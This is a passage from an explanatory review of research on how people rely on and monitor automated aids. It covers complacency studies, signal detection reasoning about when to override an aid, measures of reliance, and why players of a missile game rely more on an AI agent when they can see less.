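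The researchers worked out in advance which readings a person needed to confirm each diagnosis beyond doubt. Simple faults required two readings and harder ones three or four. The hardest required two readings and two test adjustments to the system. The researchers then measured the percentage of these checks that participants made before sending a repair order.

In the first experiment, 56 engineering students worked through five 40-minute blocks. Fourteen had no aid, and the other 42 had one of three versions of the aid in the middle three blocks. One version only diagnosed the fault, another also listed the repairs, and the most automated carried them out once the participant approved. The experimenters told these 42 students that the aid was highly reliable but imperfect, and warned them to check it. The aid's first 18 diagnoses were correct and its 19th was wrong.

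Participants made 93.5% of the necessary checks on average, and this rate stayed stable, but they looked less and less at readings that were useful but not essential. Counting clicks alone would have made participants look increasingly complacent, when they had mostly learned which checks they could skip. They did make fewer of the necessary checks when checking was more laborious, from 97.6% for the simplest faults to 91.1% for the hardest.

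Of the 42 students who had the aid, 18 accepted its wrong diagnosis. The fault wasn't unusually hard to identify, since 13 of the 14 students in the unaided baseline group got it right. Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed, and those readings plainly contradicted the aid. Students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it kept to their normal pace.

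Manzey and colleagues suspected that these students were "looking but not seeing", and tested the idea with 88 more. They stopped the simulation as soon as a participant had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had been. Of the eleven participants who accepted it, six had skipped necessary checks. The other five had made all the necessary checks, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, when the flow on their screens had been much too low.

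Eye tracking has the same limitation, because it records where people look, not what they take in. Kohn and colleagues recommend it for tasks in which the automation has its own area of the display, so a glance there probably means the person is checking the automation. It would be less useful in the darkened missile game, where a player's gaze would stay near the shared crosshair however closely they were monitoring the agent.

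The most direct test of whether people would notice an aid's failure is how they respond to its first one, but each person can be tested this way only once. The results also vary widely, with 21% of participants accepting a wrong diagnosis in one earlier study and 75% in another that used the same kind of simulation. People's response to one kind of failure may also reveal little about how they would respond to another. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey found in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* that people who had experienced missed alarms checked the alarm function more closely but were no more careful with the aid's diagnoses.

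The percentage of necessary checks that people make comes closest to measuring complacency itself, because it compares what they looked at with what they needed to look at to be certain. Whether certainty is worth the effort every time depends on how often the aid is wrong and how serious a mistake would be.

### A cleaner experiment

In the best design for the missile game, people would play with and without the agent on both a clear and a partly hidden screen. The noisy-picture experiment by Tejeda Lemus and colleagues already has this structure, with the AI on or off at every level of noise. The only change it would need is a classifier that receives the clean picture while the person sees the noisy one.

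In the game, hiding the left or right half of the screen would be better than hiding the top or bottom, because the left and right halves can be mirror images, whereas hiding the top gives players less warning. Players could press a key to reveal the hidden half for one second. As in the life-support simulation, each press would be recorded as a check, and players could look without taking over the steering. The experimenters should also tell everyone that the agent still detects the hidden missiles, since some players might otherwise assume that it can't.

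The experimenter would then make the agent aim badly wrong at particular missiles, with matching errors on each side of the screen. The errors on the visible side are the most informative. If hiding one half makes people monitor the agent less everywhere, they should catch fewer errors on the side they can still see, even though nothing there has changed. If they rely on the agent only where they lack information, they should catch those errors as often as before and leave mainly the hidden side to the agent. They should also press the key more often when the agent is less accurate, because looking is then more useful.

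Players might also miss visible errors because they are busy searching the hidden half. The record of key presses would help check this, since a player who rarely looks at the hidden half and still misses visible errors probably isn't distracted by searching.

Such an experiment would need more people than the original if the effect on control time is as small as it appeared there. The original standard error of about 0.96 seconds with 96 players implies that the difference between sessions had a standard deviation of about 9.4 seconds across players. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 1.5 seconds, the new experiment would need about (2.8 × 9.4 ÷ 1.5)² ≈ 308 players, and more to compare that difference with the one among people playing alone. Hiding part of the screen for all of each level instead of half might double the difference, and the comparison between sessions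 would then need only about 80 players.

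## How much more should a person rely on an aid when they see less?

Even with enough players, that experiment would measure only how much more people rely on the agent when they can't see part of the screen. To call the increase complacency, we would also need to know how much more they ought to rely on it. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to researchers' use of the term "complacency" on these grounds in 2000.

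### When is a missed failure a lapse?

Moray and Inagaki argued that a person can't be called complacent unless we know how often it is best to check. Missed failures alone don't show complacency, because someone with several things to watch will miss some signals however sensibly they divide their time. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article about safety investigations, quotes their warning that so-called complacent behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

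In the flight simulation by Parasuraman and colleagues, someone who glanced at the gauges once every twenty seconds would have caught about half of the ten-second malfunctions that the automated routine missed. If steering and managing the fuel left no time for more glances, catching more malfunctions would have meant doing those tasks less well.

People also tend to apply the label "complacency" after something has gone wrong. Aerossurance describes a team of railway workers near Doncaster who had a near miss in 2015 while walking back along a line that was open to trains. They all agreed that complacency was a factor. But they had already walked back once that day under the same conditions without incident, and if the second walk had also gone safely, probably nobody would have called them complacent.

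Researchers can answer part of the objection by comparing groups, as in the first 1993 experiment. If the best rate of checking was the same for the constant and changeable routines, at least one group checked too often or too rarely. The comparison can't show which group, because people with the changeable routine may have checked too often and neglected their steering.

A more direct approach is to calculate the best rate. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, did this for a flight simulation with one automated task among several. They assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention, found the one with the lowest penalty, and compared it with data from earlier experiments. The best strategy did not depend on how reliable the automation was.

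A simplified calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose each malfunction lasts ten seconds and any glance during that time reveals it. Sixty evenly spaced glances would then catch every malfunction in a ten-minute block. If the routine misses two malfunctions per block, one glance in 30 catches one on average, so glancing is worthwhile if catching a malfunction is worth more than 30 glances. If the routine misses seven, the threshold drops to about nine glances. When catching a malfunction is worth 50 glances, the best plan is therefore to look every ten seconds with either routine.

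Bagheri and Jamieson applied this standard and found that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored inefficiently. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should grow as people get used to a dependable machine. The early inefficiency may therefore have come from inexperience.

How much a person should rely on an aid depends on how much time and effort a look takes and how much it reveals, and darkness changes both. If darkening the missile game makes a look at another part of it take three times as long and halves the chance that the look reveals a problem, catching a problem has to be worth six times as much to justify looking. Checking less can then be the best policy even though the agent errs just as often.

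### Weighing one's own view against the aid's

A person who has looked still has to decide whether to trust what they saw or the aid. Signal detection theory is a mathematical treatment of such decisions, in which someone judges from uncertain evidence whether a signal is present.

Suppose a ship's lookout must say whether there is a boat ahead, and a boat is present half the time. Each look leaves an impression, which we can represent as a number x that is higher the more the view resembles a boat. Boats produce higher numbers on average, but impressions vary, so the numbers for "boat" and "no boat" form two overlapping bell curves. The distance between their centres, measured in standard deviations, is called d' (pronounced "d prime"). It measures the lookout's sensitivity, which is how well they can tell a boat from no boat. At a d' of 0 the lookout can only guess, and at 5 they are almost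 never wrong.

If we set x = 0 midway between the curves, a lookout working alone does best by reporting a boat whenever x is above zero. The proportion of correct answers is then

unaided accuracy = Φ(d' ÷ 2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A d' of 2 gives an accuracy of 84%, and a d' of 0.5 gives 60%.

The strength of a particular impression is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the impression would be with a boat ahead than without one. For two bell curves of equal width, the natural logarithm of this ratio has a simple form:

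log-likelihood ratio = d' × x

Positive values favour a boat and negative values favour open water. If fog lowers d' from 2 to 0.5, an impression with the same x is a quarter as strong on this scale.

Now give the lookout a radar program that reports "boat" or "no boat" and is right in a fraction r of cases, whichever answer is true. It reports a boat in r of the cases where there is one and in 1 − r of the cases where there isn't, so the likelihood ratio of its report is r ÷ (1 − r). If the program's errors are unrelated to the lookout's, Bayes' rule allows us to multiply the two ratios. After a report of "boat", the odds that there is a boat are

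odds = e^(d' × x) × r ÷ (1 − r)

The lookout should reject the report only when these odds fall below 1. The same reasoning applies to a report of "no boat", which gives a general rule: override the aid only when your own log-likelihood ratio against its verdict exceeds

ln(r ÷ (1 − r))

With r = 0.8, the threshold is ln 4, or 1.39, so the lookout should overrule the aid only when their own evidence favours the opposite answer by more than four to one. Bartlett and McCarley (2017) give an equivalent rule in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, crediting Robinson and Sorkin (1985).

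### The same radar in clear view and in fog

Fog doesn't affect the radar, so the threshold stays at 1.39, but reaching it in fog takes a more extreme impression. In clear view, x has to fall 1.39 ÷ 2 = 0.69 past the midpoint on the side opposite the radar's verdict. In fog, it has to fall 1.39 ÷ 0.5 = 2.77 past the midpoint, which hardly ever happens.

In clear view, the ideal lookout wrongly overrides the radar in 4.5% of the cases where it is right and correctly overrides it in 62% of the cases where it is wrong. The pair's accuracy is therefore 0.8 × 0.955 + 0.2 × 0.62, or about 89%. The table compares this with the same calculation for fog.

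| | Clear view (d' = 2) | Fog (d' = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Lookout alone is right | 84% | 60% |
| Radar alone is right | 80% | 80% |
| Ideal lookout follows the radar | 84% | 99.8% |
| Ideal lookout corrects the radar's errors | 62% | 0.6% |
| Lookout and radar together are right | 89% | 80% |

The lookout relies more on the radar and performance falls, although the radar is unchanged. An experimenter who counted missed failures, as Parasuraman and colleagues did, would find that the lookout had gone from catching most of the radar's errors to catching almost none. The lookout would seem to have become extremely complacent, despite making the best judgements anyone could with that view.

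The ideal lookout is more selective with a worse aid. If the radar is right only 60% of the time, the threshold drops to 0.41, and the lookout should follow the radar in 62% of cases in clear view and still more often, 80%, in fog. A lookout who followed it nearly every time would now be relying on it too much.

When one kind of mistake is worse than the other, poor visibility can be a reason to accept one of the aid's two reports less often. Suppose that missing a boat is ten times as bad as reporting one that isn't there, and that the 80% radar reports "no boat". The lookout should accept this report only if their own evidence favours open water by at least 2.5 to one. They should therefore accept it in 58% of cases in clear view but only 5% in fog, where their evidence is seldom that strong. They should accept a report of "boat" almost always, whatever the weather. Because people have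 weaker evidence of their own in poor visibility, their decision should depend more on other considerations, including how bad each mistake would be.

The rule also requires the lookout to know how accurate the radar is and how much worse their own view has become. It fails if the lookout and the radar tend to be wrong about the same cases, because multiplying the ratios then counts some of the evidence twice. People seem to have trouble with this. Radiologists gave an AI's information too little weight relative to their own and ignored the overlap between the two, according to the abstract of a working paper by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023).

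### How people compare with the ideal

Bartlett and McCarley tested 113 people in three experiments that come close to the conditions of the calculation. Participants judged whether each speckled image contained more blue or more orange, when the true mix was about 52 to 48. In some blocks, an aid gave its verdict just before the image appeared. The experimenters told participants that the aid was right 93% of the time. They generated its verdicts separately from the image, so its errors were unrelated to anything in the picture that might mislead a person.

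Participants were right about 84% of the time alone and about 90% with the aid. They would have done better by copying the aid every time. A person with the same eyesight could have reached about 95% by following the override rule.

Participants in the first experiment, who saw a number showing how strong the aid's evidence was along with each verdict, did no better than those in the second, who saw only the verdict. The pattern was much the same in the third experiment, which used a points system. Overall sensitivity was close to what people would have achieved by deferring to the aid on a random 93% of trials. But they leaned toward the aid's answers much less than that strategy would require, so they probably used another strategy that worked about as well.

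Other tasks give similar results. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) reports that people using an aid to match faces performed most like the least efficient models in the comparison. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (McCarley, 2020) found that people worked much less efficiently with an aid than pairs of people did with each other.

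People come closer to the ideal when the aid is poor. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, compared aids that were 60%, 85% and 96% reliable, and the two better aids improved people's performance. But as reliability fell, performance got closer to the best level possible with the aid. Bartlett's doctoral thesis, *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), explains that this happens because the best thing to do with a nearly useless aid is to ignore it.

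The experiment most relevant to fog, *Leaving money on the table* (2025), varied both the difficulty of the task and the reliability of the aid. In it, 127 people did a detection task with and without an aid. Their aided performance fell furthest below the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was most difficult. The researchers' explanation is that people don't increase their dependence on the aid enough when it gets better or when their own job gets harder.

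Suppose the lookout in fog still overrides the radar whenever x falls more than 0.69 past the midpoint, which was the right rule in clear view. They then follow the radar in 80% of cases when they should follow it in 99.8%, and the pair is right only 73% of the time, compared with 80% for the radar alone.

These findings make it harder to assume that extra reliance in poor visibility is excessive, since people in detection tasks usually rely too little on a good aid to begin with. But they don't rule out complacency in the missile game. Participants in these experiments had one task and answered every case, unlike the busy participants in the flight simulation. Bartlett and McCarley also told their participants the aid's exact accuracy and gave them feedback after each answer. A person can undervalue an aid when judging one image at a time and still forget to check it when busy with something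 else.

### Speed, difficulty and the weight of advice

Efficiency can also mean how quickly people process what they see. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 36 students to sort shapes as closer to a circle or an ellipse, with an aid that was right 82% of the time, an aid that was right 50% of the time, and no aid. They calculated a ratio from response times with and without the aid, where 1 means the aid leaves efficiency unchanged. When the aid's suggestion was correct, the ratio was generally about 1. The aids still clearly helped with difficult shapes, so people gained most where their own judgement was weakest.

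This ratio compares people with their own unaided performance, not with the best possible performance, so a value of 1 does not mean they used the aid well. One of the exclusions is questionable because it may have removed students who were using the aid sensibly. Zhang and colleagues dropped four students who were right less than half the time on difficult shapes when the 82% aid was wrong, on the grounds that they had not engaged with the task. If we treat the difficult shapes as a separate task, the override rule implies that anyone who could sort fewer than about 81% of them alone should have accepted most of the aid's wrong suggestions.

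The weight people give to advice should depend on how much they know themselves. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong tested this in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, using predictions of demand for 20 products. Participants could see an algorithm's prediction for each product and sometimes had useful information that the algorithm lacked, as a shopkeeper might know about a local festival that doesn't appear in past sales.

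In one study, people tended toward a fixed compromise between their own prediction and the algorithm's, whether or not they had information the algorithm lacked. They therefore relied on the algorithm too much when their own information was valuable and too little when it wasn't. This increased prediction error by 20% to 61%. Showing people which features the algorithm used cut the error by 25%, even though they still couldn't see how it combined them. A further intervention, which encouraged people to depart from the algorithm only on the basis of their private information, cut it by 34%.

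In the dark, the player of the missile game, rather than the agent, lacks information. Someone with a fixed habit of compromise would give the agent no more weight than in clear view. If players do hand over more of the aiming when they can't see, as Daronnat's small difference in steering suggests, they are adjusting in the right direction according to the theory, though they may be adjusting too much.

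### Relying too much and relying in the wrong cases

The figures for how often the lookout follows the radar include cases in which the lookout would have given the same answer anyway. Guo and colleagues exclude these by counting only cases in which the person's own judgement differs from the AI's recommendation. Fog has a much larger effect on this measure. The ideal lookout follows the radar in 46% of disagreements in clear view and 99.5% in fog.

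Many researchers define appropriate reliance as accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. By that definition, the ideal lookout in fog relies far too much on the radar, because they accept 99.4% of its errors. Guo and colleagues point out that the definition also leads to contradictory conclusions about real experiments. Teams of people and AI systems often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people rely on the AI too little. Yet when researchers apply this definition, they find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, and conclude that people rely on the AI too much.

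Their alternative is to compare the person with two imaginary decision-makers. The ideal one knows the odds that each recommendation is right and always picks the better one. The constrained one is just as good at judging the odds but has to side with the AI as often as the real person did. The real person's shortfall then splits into two parts:

reliance loss = (ideal score − constrained score) ÷ Δ

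discrimination loss = (constrained score − actual score) ÷ Δ

Here Δ is the ideal score minus the score of the better of two simple policies, always following the person or always following the AI. Reliance loss is the score lost by siding with the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss is the score lost by siding with it in the wrong cases.

A lookout with a clear view might side with the radar in 46% of disagreements, which is the ideal proportion, but pick those cases at random. This lookout has no reliance loss, so the whole shortfall is discrimination loss. They would be right 82% of the time, compared with 84% if they ignored the radar.

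Guo and colleagues found something similar when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI of roughly their own ability. The participants relied on the AI more than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of their shortfall came from choosing the wrong questions on which to follow the AI.

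To use the method in a study of visibility, researchers would have to give the ideal decision-maker the same restricted view as the person. If the ideal lookout could see through the fog, the harm caused by the fog would count as the real lookout's failure to discriminate.

With the view restricted in this way, a lookout can gain little by being selective. Δ is 4.7 percentage points in clear view and less than 0.02 in fog. By always following the radar, the lookout would lose about nine percentage points in clear view but almost nothing in fog. Guo and colleagues describe a comparable case in an experiment by Lai and Tan on detecting fake hotel reviews, where the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker could hardly improve on always following it.

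## Why do people who see less rely more?

The ideal lookout relies more on the radar in fog because they know how accurate it is and how much worse their own view has become. Someone playing the missile game in the dark knows neither of these things, so if they leave more of the aiming to the agent, they must have some other reason.

Players who see less may lose confidence in their own aim, or find checking the agent too much trouble. The agent may draw their attention to whatever it is aiming at. Some of its mistakes may happen out of sight, which would make it seem better than it is. Players may also feel less responsible when they share the job with a machine.

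The extra reliance is a mistake under some of these explanations but not others. A player whose aim has got worse is right to lose confidence in it, but one who overrates the agent because they couldn't see its errors is wrong about the agent, even if they judged what they did see sensibly.

The evidence for all of these explanations is indirect. Daronnat hid parts of the screen but did not compare the explanations. Researchers who have studied them individually changed something other than visibility, such as how hard the task was or whether people had a partner, so applying their results to the dark screen is an inference. That inference is safest for self-confidence, because darkness certainly makes the game harder.

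### Less confidence in one's own aim

In 1994 John Lee and Neville Moray reported that people tend to leave a job to automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves to do the job by hand. If a player notices that their aim is worse in the dark, their self-confidence falls while their trust in the agent stays the same, so they become more likely to rely on the agent.

Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, turned this rule into a mathematical model. At each step n, a person holds a belief B about how capable the automation is and another about how capable they are themselves. While they can observe the performance in question, their belief moves toward the true capability C:

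B(n) = B(n−1) + (C(n−1) − B(n−1)) ÷ b₁

The number b₁ is larger when the display conveys less. At 1, the person learns the true capability straight away, and at 100 they barely notice a gradual change. If they can't observe the performance at all, their belief drifts back toward what they thought at the start:

B(n) = B(n−1) + (B at the start − B(n−1)) ÷ b₀

Trust T follows the belief about the automation, and self-confidence SC follows the belief about oneself. Both lag behind, at a rate set by s:

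T(n) = (1 − s) × T(n−1) + s × B(automation) + noise

SC(n) = (1 − s) × SC(n−1) + s × B(self) + noise

The person's preference for automation is T − SC. They hand over control when it rises above a threshold θ and take control back when it falls below −θ. In between, they don't switch.

Suppose a player is steering by hand, with trust and self-confidence both at 0.7, when the screen goes dark. The agent's true capability stays at 0.7, but the player's drops to 0.3. With b₁ = 2, s = 0.5, θ = 0.27 and no noise, self-confidence falls to 0.6, then 0.5, then 0.425. At the third step, trust exceeds self-confidence by 0.275, which is more than θ, so the player hands over to the agent even though their trust in it hasn't risen. With b₁ = 10, they don't hand over until the twelfth step. In this model, poor visibility can therefore either encourage or delay reliance, since it lowers the player's ability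 but may also make them slower to notice the drop.

The extra reliance should also continue after the screen clears. While the agent is steering, the player can't observe their own aim, so they won't find out that it has recovered. In the example, they would take over again only if there were some random fluctuation, because their self-confidence would have to reach 0.97 and can drift back only to 0.7.

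Gao and Lee compared the model with data from 24 people who ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant, either by hand or automatically, while faults affected one mode or the other. Some heard sounds that tracked the state of the plant, and others heard unrelated noise. The example uses the values of b₁ that Gao and Lee chose for these two groups. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variation in how much people used the automation, depending on the condition.

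The model's good fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because Gao and Lee chose some of the model's settings to fit the same data. They acknowledge that a good fit is not a sufficient test. Each trial also began with the automation on, so people who were slow to notice a fault kept using the automation by default. This would look like over-reliance even if they had no preference for it.

In the simulations, small changes in the balance between trust and self-confidence had large effects. The curve Gao and Lee fitted to the results gives a 61% chance of using the automation when the two are equal and 88% when trust is 0.3 higher.

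### Harder questions and the same advice

Experiments on advice can make a person's task harder without changing the quality of the advice. In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) asked participants to estimate how many people were in a photograph, showed them another estimate, and let them revise their own. The hard photographs showed crowds of up to 5,000. Each easy photograph was a quarter of a hard one, enlarged to the same size.

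In the first experiment, with 530 people, the advice was always the true number. Some participants believed that it came from an algorithm and others that it was the average guess of 5,000 people. The researchers measured how far people moved toward it:

weight on advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The weight was 0.15 higher for hard photographs than for easy ones. People were also less confident in their first estimates of the hard photographs, by about 0.6 on a four-point scale. In models that separated the two sources of advice, the difference in weight between hard and easy photographs was 0.13, and it fell to 0.08 when the researchers also controlled for initial confidence and other factors. Lower confidence may therefore explain part of the extra reliance,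 but probably not all of it.

In the third experiment, half of the advice was twice the true number. Bogert and colleagues found that people gave accurate advice about 0.11 more weight than inaccurate advice when it came from a crowd, and the difference was slightly larger when it came from an algorithm. This difference shrank by about 0.15 on hard photographs, so it seems to have disappeared. People who can't count the people in a photograph themselves have little basis for noticing that the advice is far too high.

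A 2007 paper by Francesca Gino and Don Moore reported that people give advice too much weight on hard tasks and too little on easy ones. That finding is now in doubt. In a statement on Many Co-Authors' *Effects Of Task Difficulty On Use Of Advice*, a web page about where the paper's data came from, Moore writes that a replication failed to confirm the results. He believes Gino collected and analysed the data, says he never had access to the raw data, and is unsure what to think of the paper's claims. The 2021 experiments are better evidence, although they show only that people relied more on advice they had good reason to follow.

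People don't always turn to others when their own judgement is poor. *They don't Know Better than I do* describes experiments in which people judged displays of moving dots and could see how a group had answered. Participants in the first experiment were right less than 70% of the time on average, but the researchers concluded that people prefer seeing for themselves to using the wisdom of crowds. Players of the missile game may see the agent quite differently, since it is a machine with its own sensors and not a crowd of strangers.

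Daronnat's averages fit the self-confidence explanation surprisingly well. Ranking the five sessions with the agent by the share of missiles destroyed gives the same order as ranking them by how long players steered, apart from a tie between darkness and the hidden bottom half. Players steered most with the top half hidden, when the pair did best, and least in the two sessions where the pair did worst. They may have steered less when they could tell they were aiming badly. But the pair could also have destroyed fewer missiles because the player steered less.

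Self-confidence explains the trust ratings less well. Average trust was higher under every occlusion than on the clear screen, but a less confident player can let the agent do more of the aiming without trusting it more.

Researchers could test whether low self-confidence causes the reliance by telling players how well they aim alone in the dark. If it does, players who learn that they aim better than they thought should steer more, even though the screen is just as dark and the agent just as good.

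### Checking that takes more effort

A player has to notice the agent's mistake before correcting it. On a clear screen a glance is enough, but in the dark the player may have to take over the crosshair to search. If each look takes more effort and reveals no more, people will probably look less often and catch fewer mistakes, even if their trust and self-confidence haven't changed.

People check less when checking takes more effort, though Manzey and colleagues found only a small drop in the life-support simulation. Other tasks can also make checking harder, as steering and managing fuel probably did in the 1993 flight simulation.

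In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) describe an experiment with an augmented-reality headset in which 56 people searched a room containing 48 objects made of toy bricks. Before each search, participants studied a picture of the target for five seconds. They then searched without help or with one of three aids: an arrow pointing to the object, a small map marking its location, or the picture of the target, which stayed in view.

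For half of the participants, the aid was wrong on 17% of trials. On those trials, a lookalike that differed in details of colour and shape replaced the target, so the correct response was to report that the target wasn't there. The experimenters had warned these participants that the aids might not be perfectly reliable.

When the arrow was right, people answered correctly 89% of the time, but when it was wrong, only 13%. With the picture in view, accuracy fell from 80% when the cue was right to 43% when it was wrong. (One sentence in the paper implies 57% instead of 43%, but 43% fits the error rate reported later.) Each person saw only two wrong cues of each kind, so the wrong-cue percentages come from about 56 trials each. Even so, the difference between the arrow and the picture is far too large to be due to chance.

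Warden and colleagues attribute the arrow's poor result to how compelling it was, since it seemed to be part of the room and took no effort to interpret. But this doesn't explain the map's result very well. The map stayed in a fixed place on the display, and people had to work out which part of the room it referred to. Yet when the map was wrong, accuracy was almost the same as with the arrow.

The effort of checking could explain both results. People who followed the arrow or the map had to compare the object with their memory of a picture they had seen several seconds earlier, while those who still had the picture could compare the two directly. But the arrow and the map also showed people where to look, which the picture didn't, so the experiment can't establish which difference mattered. Another experiment could test this by showing the picture beside the arrow. If the effort of checking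 is what matters, people should then catch many more of the arrow's mistakes.

The same idea would work in the missile game, using the key that reveals a hidden part of the screen for one second. The view would appear at once for some players and after a delay for others. Both groups would see the same amount with each look and have equally accurate agents. If people rely on the agent because of the time or effort of checking, players with the delay should look less often and leave more bad aims uncorrected. They should also look more often when the experimenters increase the penalty for losing a city, because each look is then more valuable.

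### Looking where the agent aims

In the dark missile game, the lit area follows the crosshair, so when the agent steers, its choice of target also determines what the player can see. The player sees the missile the agent picked but not the ones it passed over, and may come to treat the agent's target as the only one that matters.

In a milder version of this, called attentional tunnelling, people concentrate on what a display marks and miss other things in plain view. In *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), Michelle Yeh and Christopher Wickens had 16 military personnel pilot an unmanned aircraft and search for targets camouflaged in the terrain. The display marked some targets and was right either every time or 75% of the time. Warden and colleagues report that the marking made people worse at detecting high-priority threats that the display hadn't marked.

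Yeh (2000), in *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, also found that cues helped people find expected targets but drew attention away from unexpected ones. People noticed more of the unexpected targets beside a cued object when the cues were only partly reliable. They seem to have sensibly spread their attention more widely when they had reason to doubt the aid, which suggests that the cues did not simply capture their eyes.

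Cues are also attractive because they save a lot of time. Warden and colleagues use a standard formula for how long it takes to find one object among n others by inspecting them one at a time:

search time = a + n × T ÷ 2

T is the time needed to inspect one object, and a is the time needed to confirm the target and respond. The formula divides by two because people find the target after inspecting half of the objects on average. Warden and colleagues estimate T at about 0.4 seconds from their data, so searching the room's 48 objects would take 48 × 0.4 ÷ 2 = 9.6 seconds. A person who follows the arrow inspects only one object, which takes 0.4 seconds. Ignoring the arrow to catch an occasional error therefore adds more than nine seconds to every trial.

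In studies of tunnelling, people overlook things that are still visible. In the dark, players can't see those things, so they may miss them even if their attention hasn't narrowed. Daronnat's results also show that players can steer less even when an aid doesn't guide where they look. When the bottom half of the screen was hidden, the agent had no control over what players saw, yet they steered about as little as in the dark.

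Players' minds might also wander from the game. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes an experiment by Casner and Schooler in which pilots flew an approach to landing in a simulator. When the automation was doing more and the pilots didn't need to interact with it, they were more likely to be thinking about something unrelated than planning the rest of the flight. A dark screen gives players less to watch, so their minds might wander more. If so, they should be slower to fire even at missiles inside the lit area. Mind wandering is less likely in the missile game than in a cockpit, though, because players have to keep deciding when to shoot.

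An experimenter could test whether the agent directs players' attention by separating the light from the crosshair. For one group, the lit area would follow the agent's crosshair as before. For a second group, a lit area of the same size would drift around the screen on a fixed path, often leaving the crosshair in darkness and making it harder to aim by hand. The self-confidence explanation implies that the second group should rely on the agent more than the first, but if people rely on the agent because it directs their attention, the second group should rely on it less.

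### Mistakes that happen out of sight

People judge how reliable an aid is partly from the successes and failures they see. If an obstruction hides more of the failures, the aid will look better than it is.

Suppose an agent performs 100 actions and gets 20 wrong, so its true reliability is 80%. If the player sees all 80 successes but only 10 of the errors, the agent appears to be right in 80 of 90 cases, or 89%. If the player also misses half of the successes, they see 40 successes and 10 errors, so the agent appears to be right 80% of the time, which matches its true reliability.

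| What the player can't see | Successes seen | Errors seen | Apparent reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Half of the errors | 80 | 10 | 89% |
| Half of the errors and half of the successes | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Half of the successes | 40 | 20 | 67% |

In general, if r is the true reliability, u the fraction of successes that the player sees and v the fraction of errors,

apparent reliability = r × u ÷ (r × u + (1 − r) × v)

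The agent looks better than it is only if u is larger than v. Overestimating an aid's accuracy can considerably change how people use it. A lookout who thinks the radar is right eight times out of nine will overrule it only on evidence stronger than eight to one. For a radar that is right 80% of the time, evidence stronger than four to one is enough.

Hiding successes and errors equally can still preserve a mistaken belief, because the player has less evidence to correct it. A player might expect the agent to be right 95% of the time, and hold this view as firmly as if they had already seen 19 successes and one failure. If the agent then gets 80 of 100 actions right, the player would lower their estimate to (19 + 80) ÷ 120, or 82.5%, after watching all 100, but only to (19 + 8) ÷ 30, or 90%, after watching a representative ten. A player who underestimated the agent at first would stay too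 pessimistic for the same reason.

Darkness in the missile game probably hides failures more than successes, since players tend to see the missiles that the agent reaches and miss the ones it never gets to. Hiding the bottom half of the screen affects the two more evenly, since it covers some of the missiles that the agent destroys as well as the ones that get through. This would explain why trust was highest in the dark and only slightly higher with the bottom half hidden than on the clear screen. The explanation is incomplete, though, because trust was also fairly high when the top half was hidden, and practice may have raised trust in all four sessions.

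People who know that something has gone wrong may still not know what caused it. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied 26 people playing a naval battle game with two AI advisers. Every minute, players divided their aircraft between attacking the enemy's carrier and defending their own. One adviser advised on attack and the other on defence. Each game ended with a score.

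The timing of the defence had the larger effect on the score. Players tended to do better if they sent out defenders late and a few at a time, but the defence adviser recommended sending several at once as soon as the enemy arrived. After a bad game, players who had attacked early often delayed their attack in the next game but kept the same defence. Parakh and Feigh conclude that these players blamed the wrong choice because the result came only after a long series of decisions.

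This explanation is plausible, but everyone in the experiment received the final result at the end of the game. Without a group that got feedback sooner, we can't tell whether the delay caused the misplaced blame. Players could also see a running score, so the feedback wasn't entirely delayed.

Players could be similarly confused in the dark. A player who loses a city may not know whether the agent aimed badly, failed to reach the missile in time, or had the crosshair in the right place while the player hesitated. The player could then trust the agent too much or too little, depending on whom they blame.

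Experimenters could prevent unseen errors from inflating trust by telling people how accurate the aid is. In *Adapting to the algorithm*, for example, the researchers told participants that an aid for judging moving dots was right 70% of the time. If players of the missile game were also told the agent's accuracy and still relied on it more in the dark, unseen errors would be an unlikely cause.

After each level, researchers could also show players a replay of everything they missed. If unseen errors had inflated trust and reliance, both should fall in the next level, even though the screen would be just as dark. Trust inflated this way should also build up gradually, because players need to watch the agent for a while before missing errors can distort their opinion of it, whereas the extra effort of checking should affect them as soon as the screen goes dark.

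### Sharing the job with a machine

People sometimes put less effort into a task when they do it as part of a group. Psychologists call this social loafing, and it is more common when nobody can tell who contributed what, when a partner is doing well, and when one person's work duplicates another's. Hiding part of the task could encourage social loafing, because the player may find it harder to see how their contribution affects the result.

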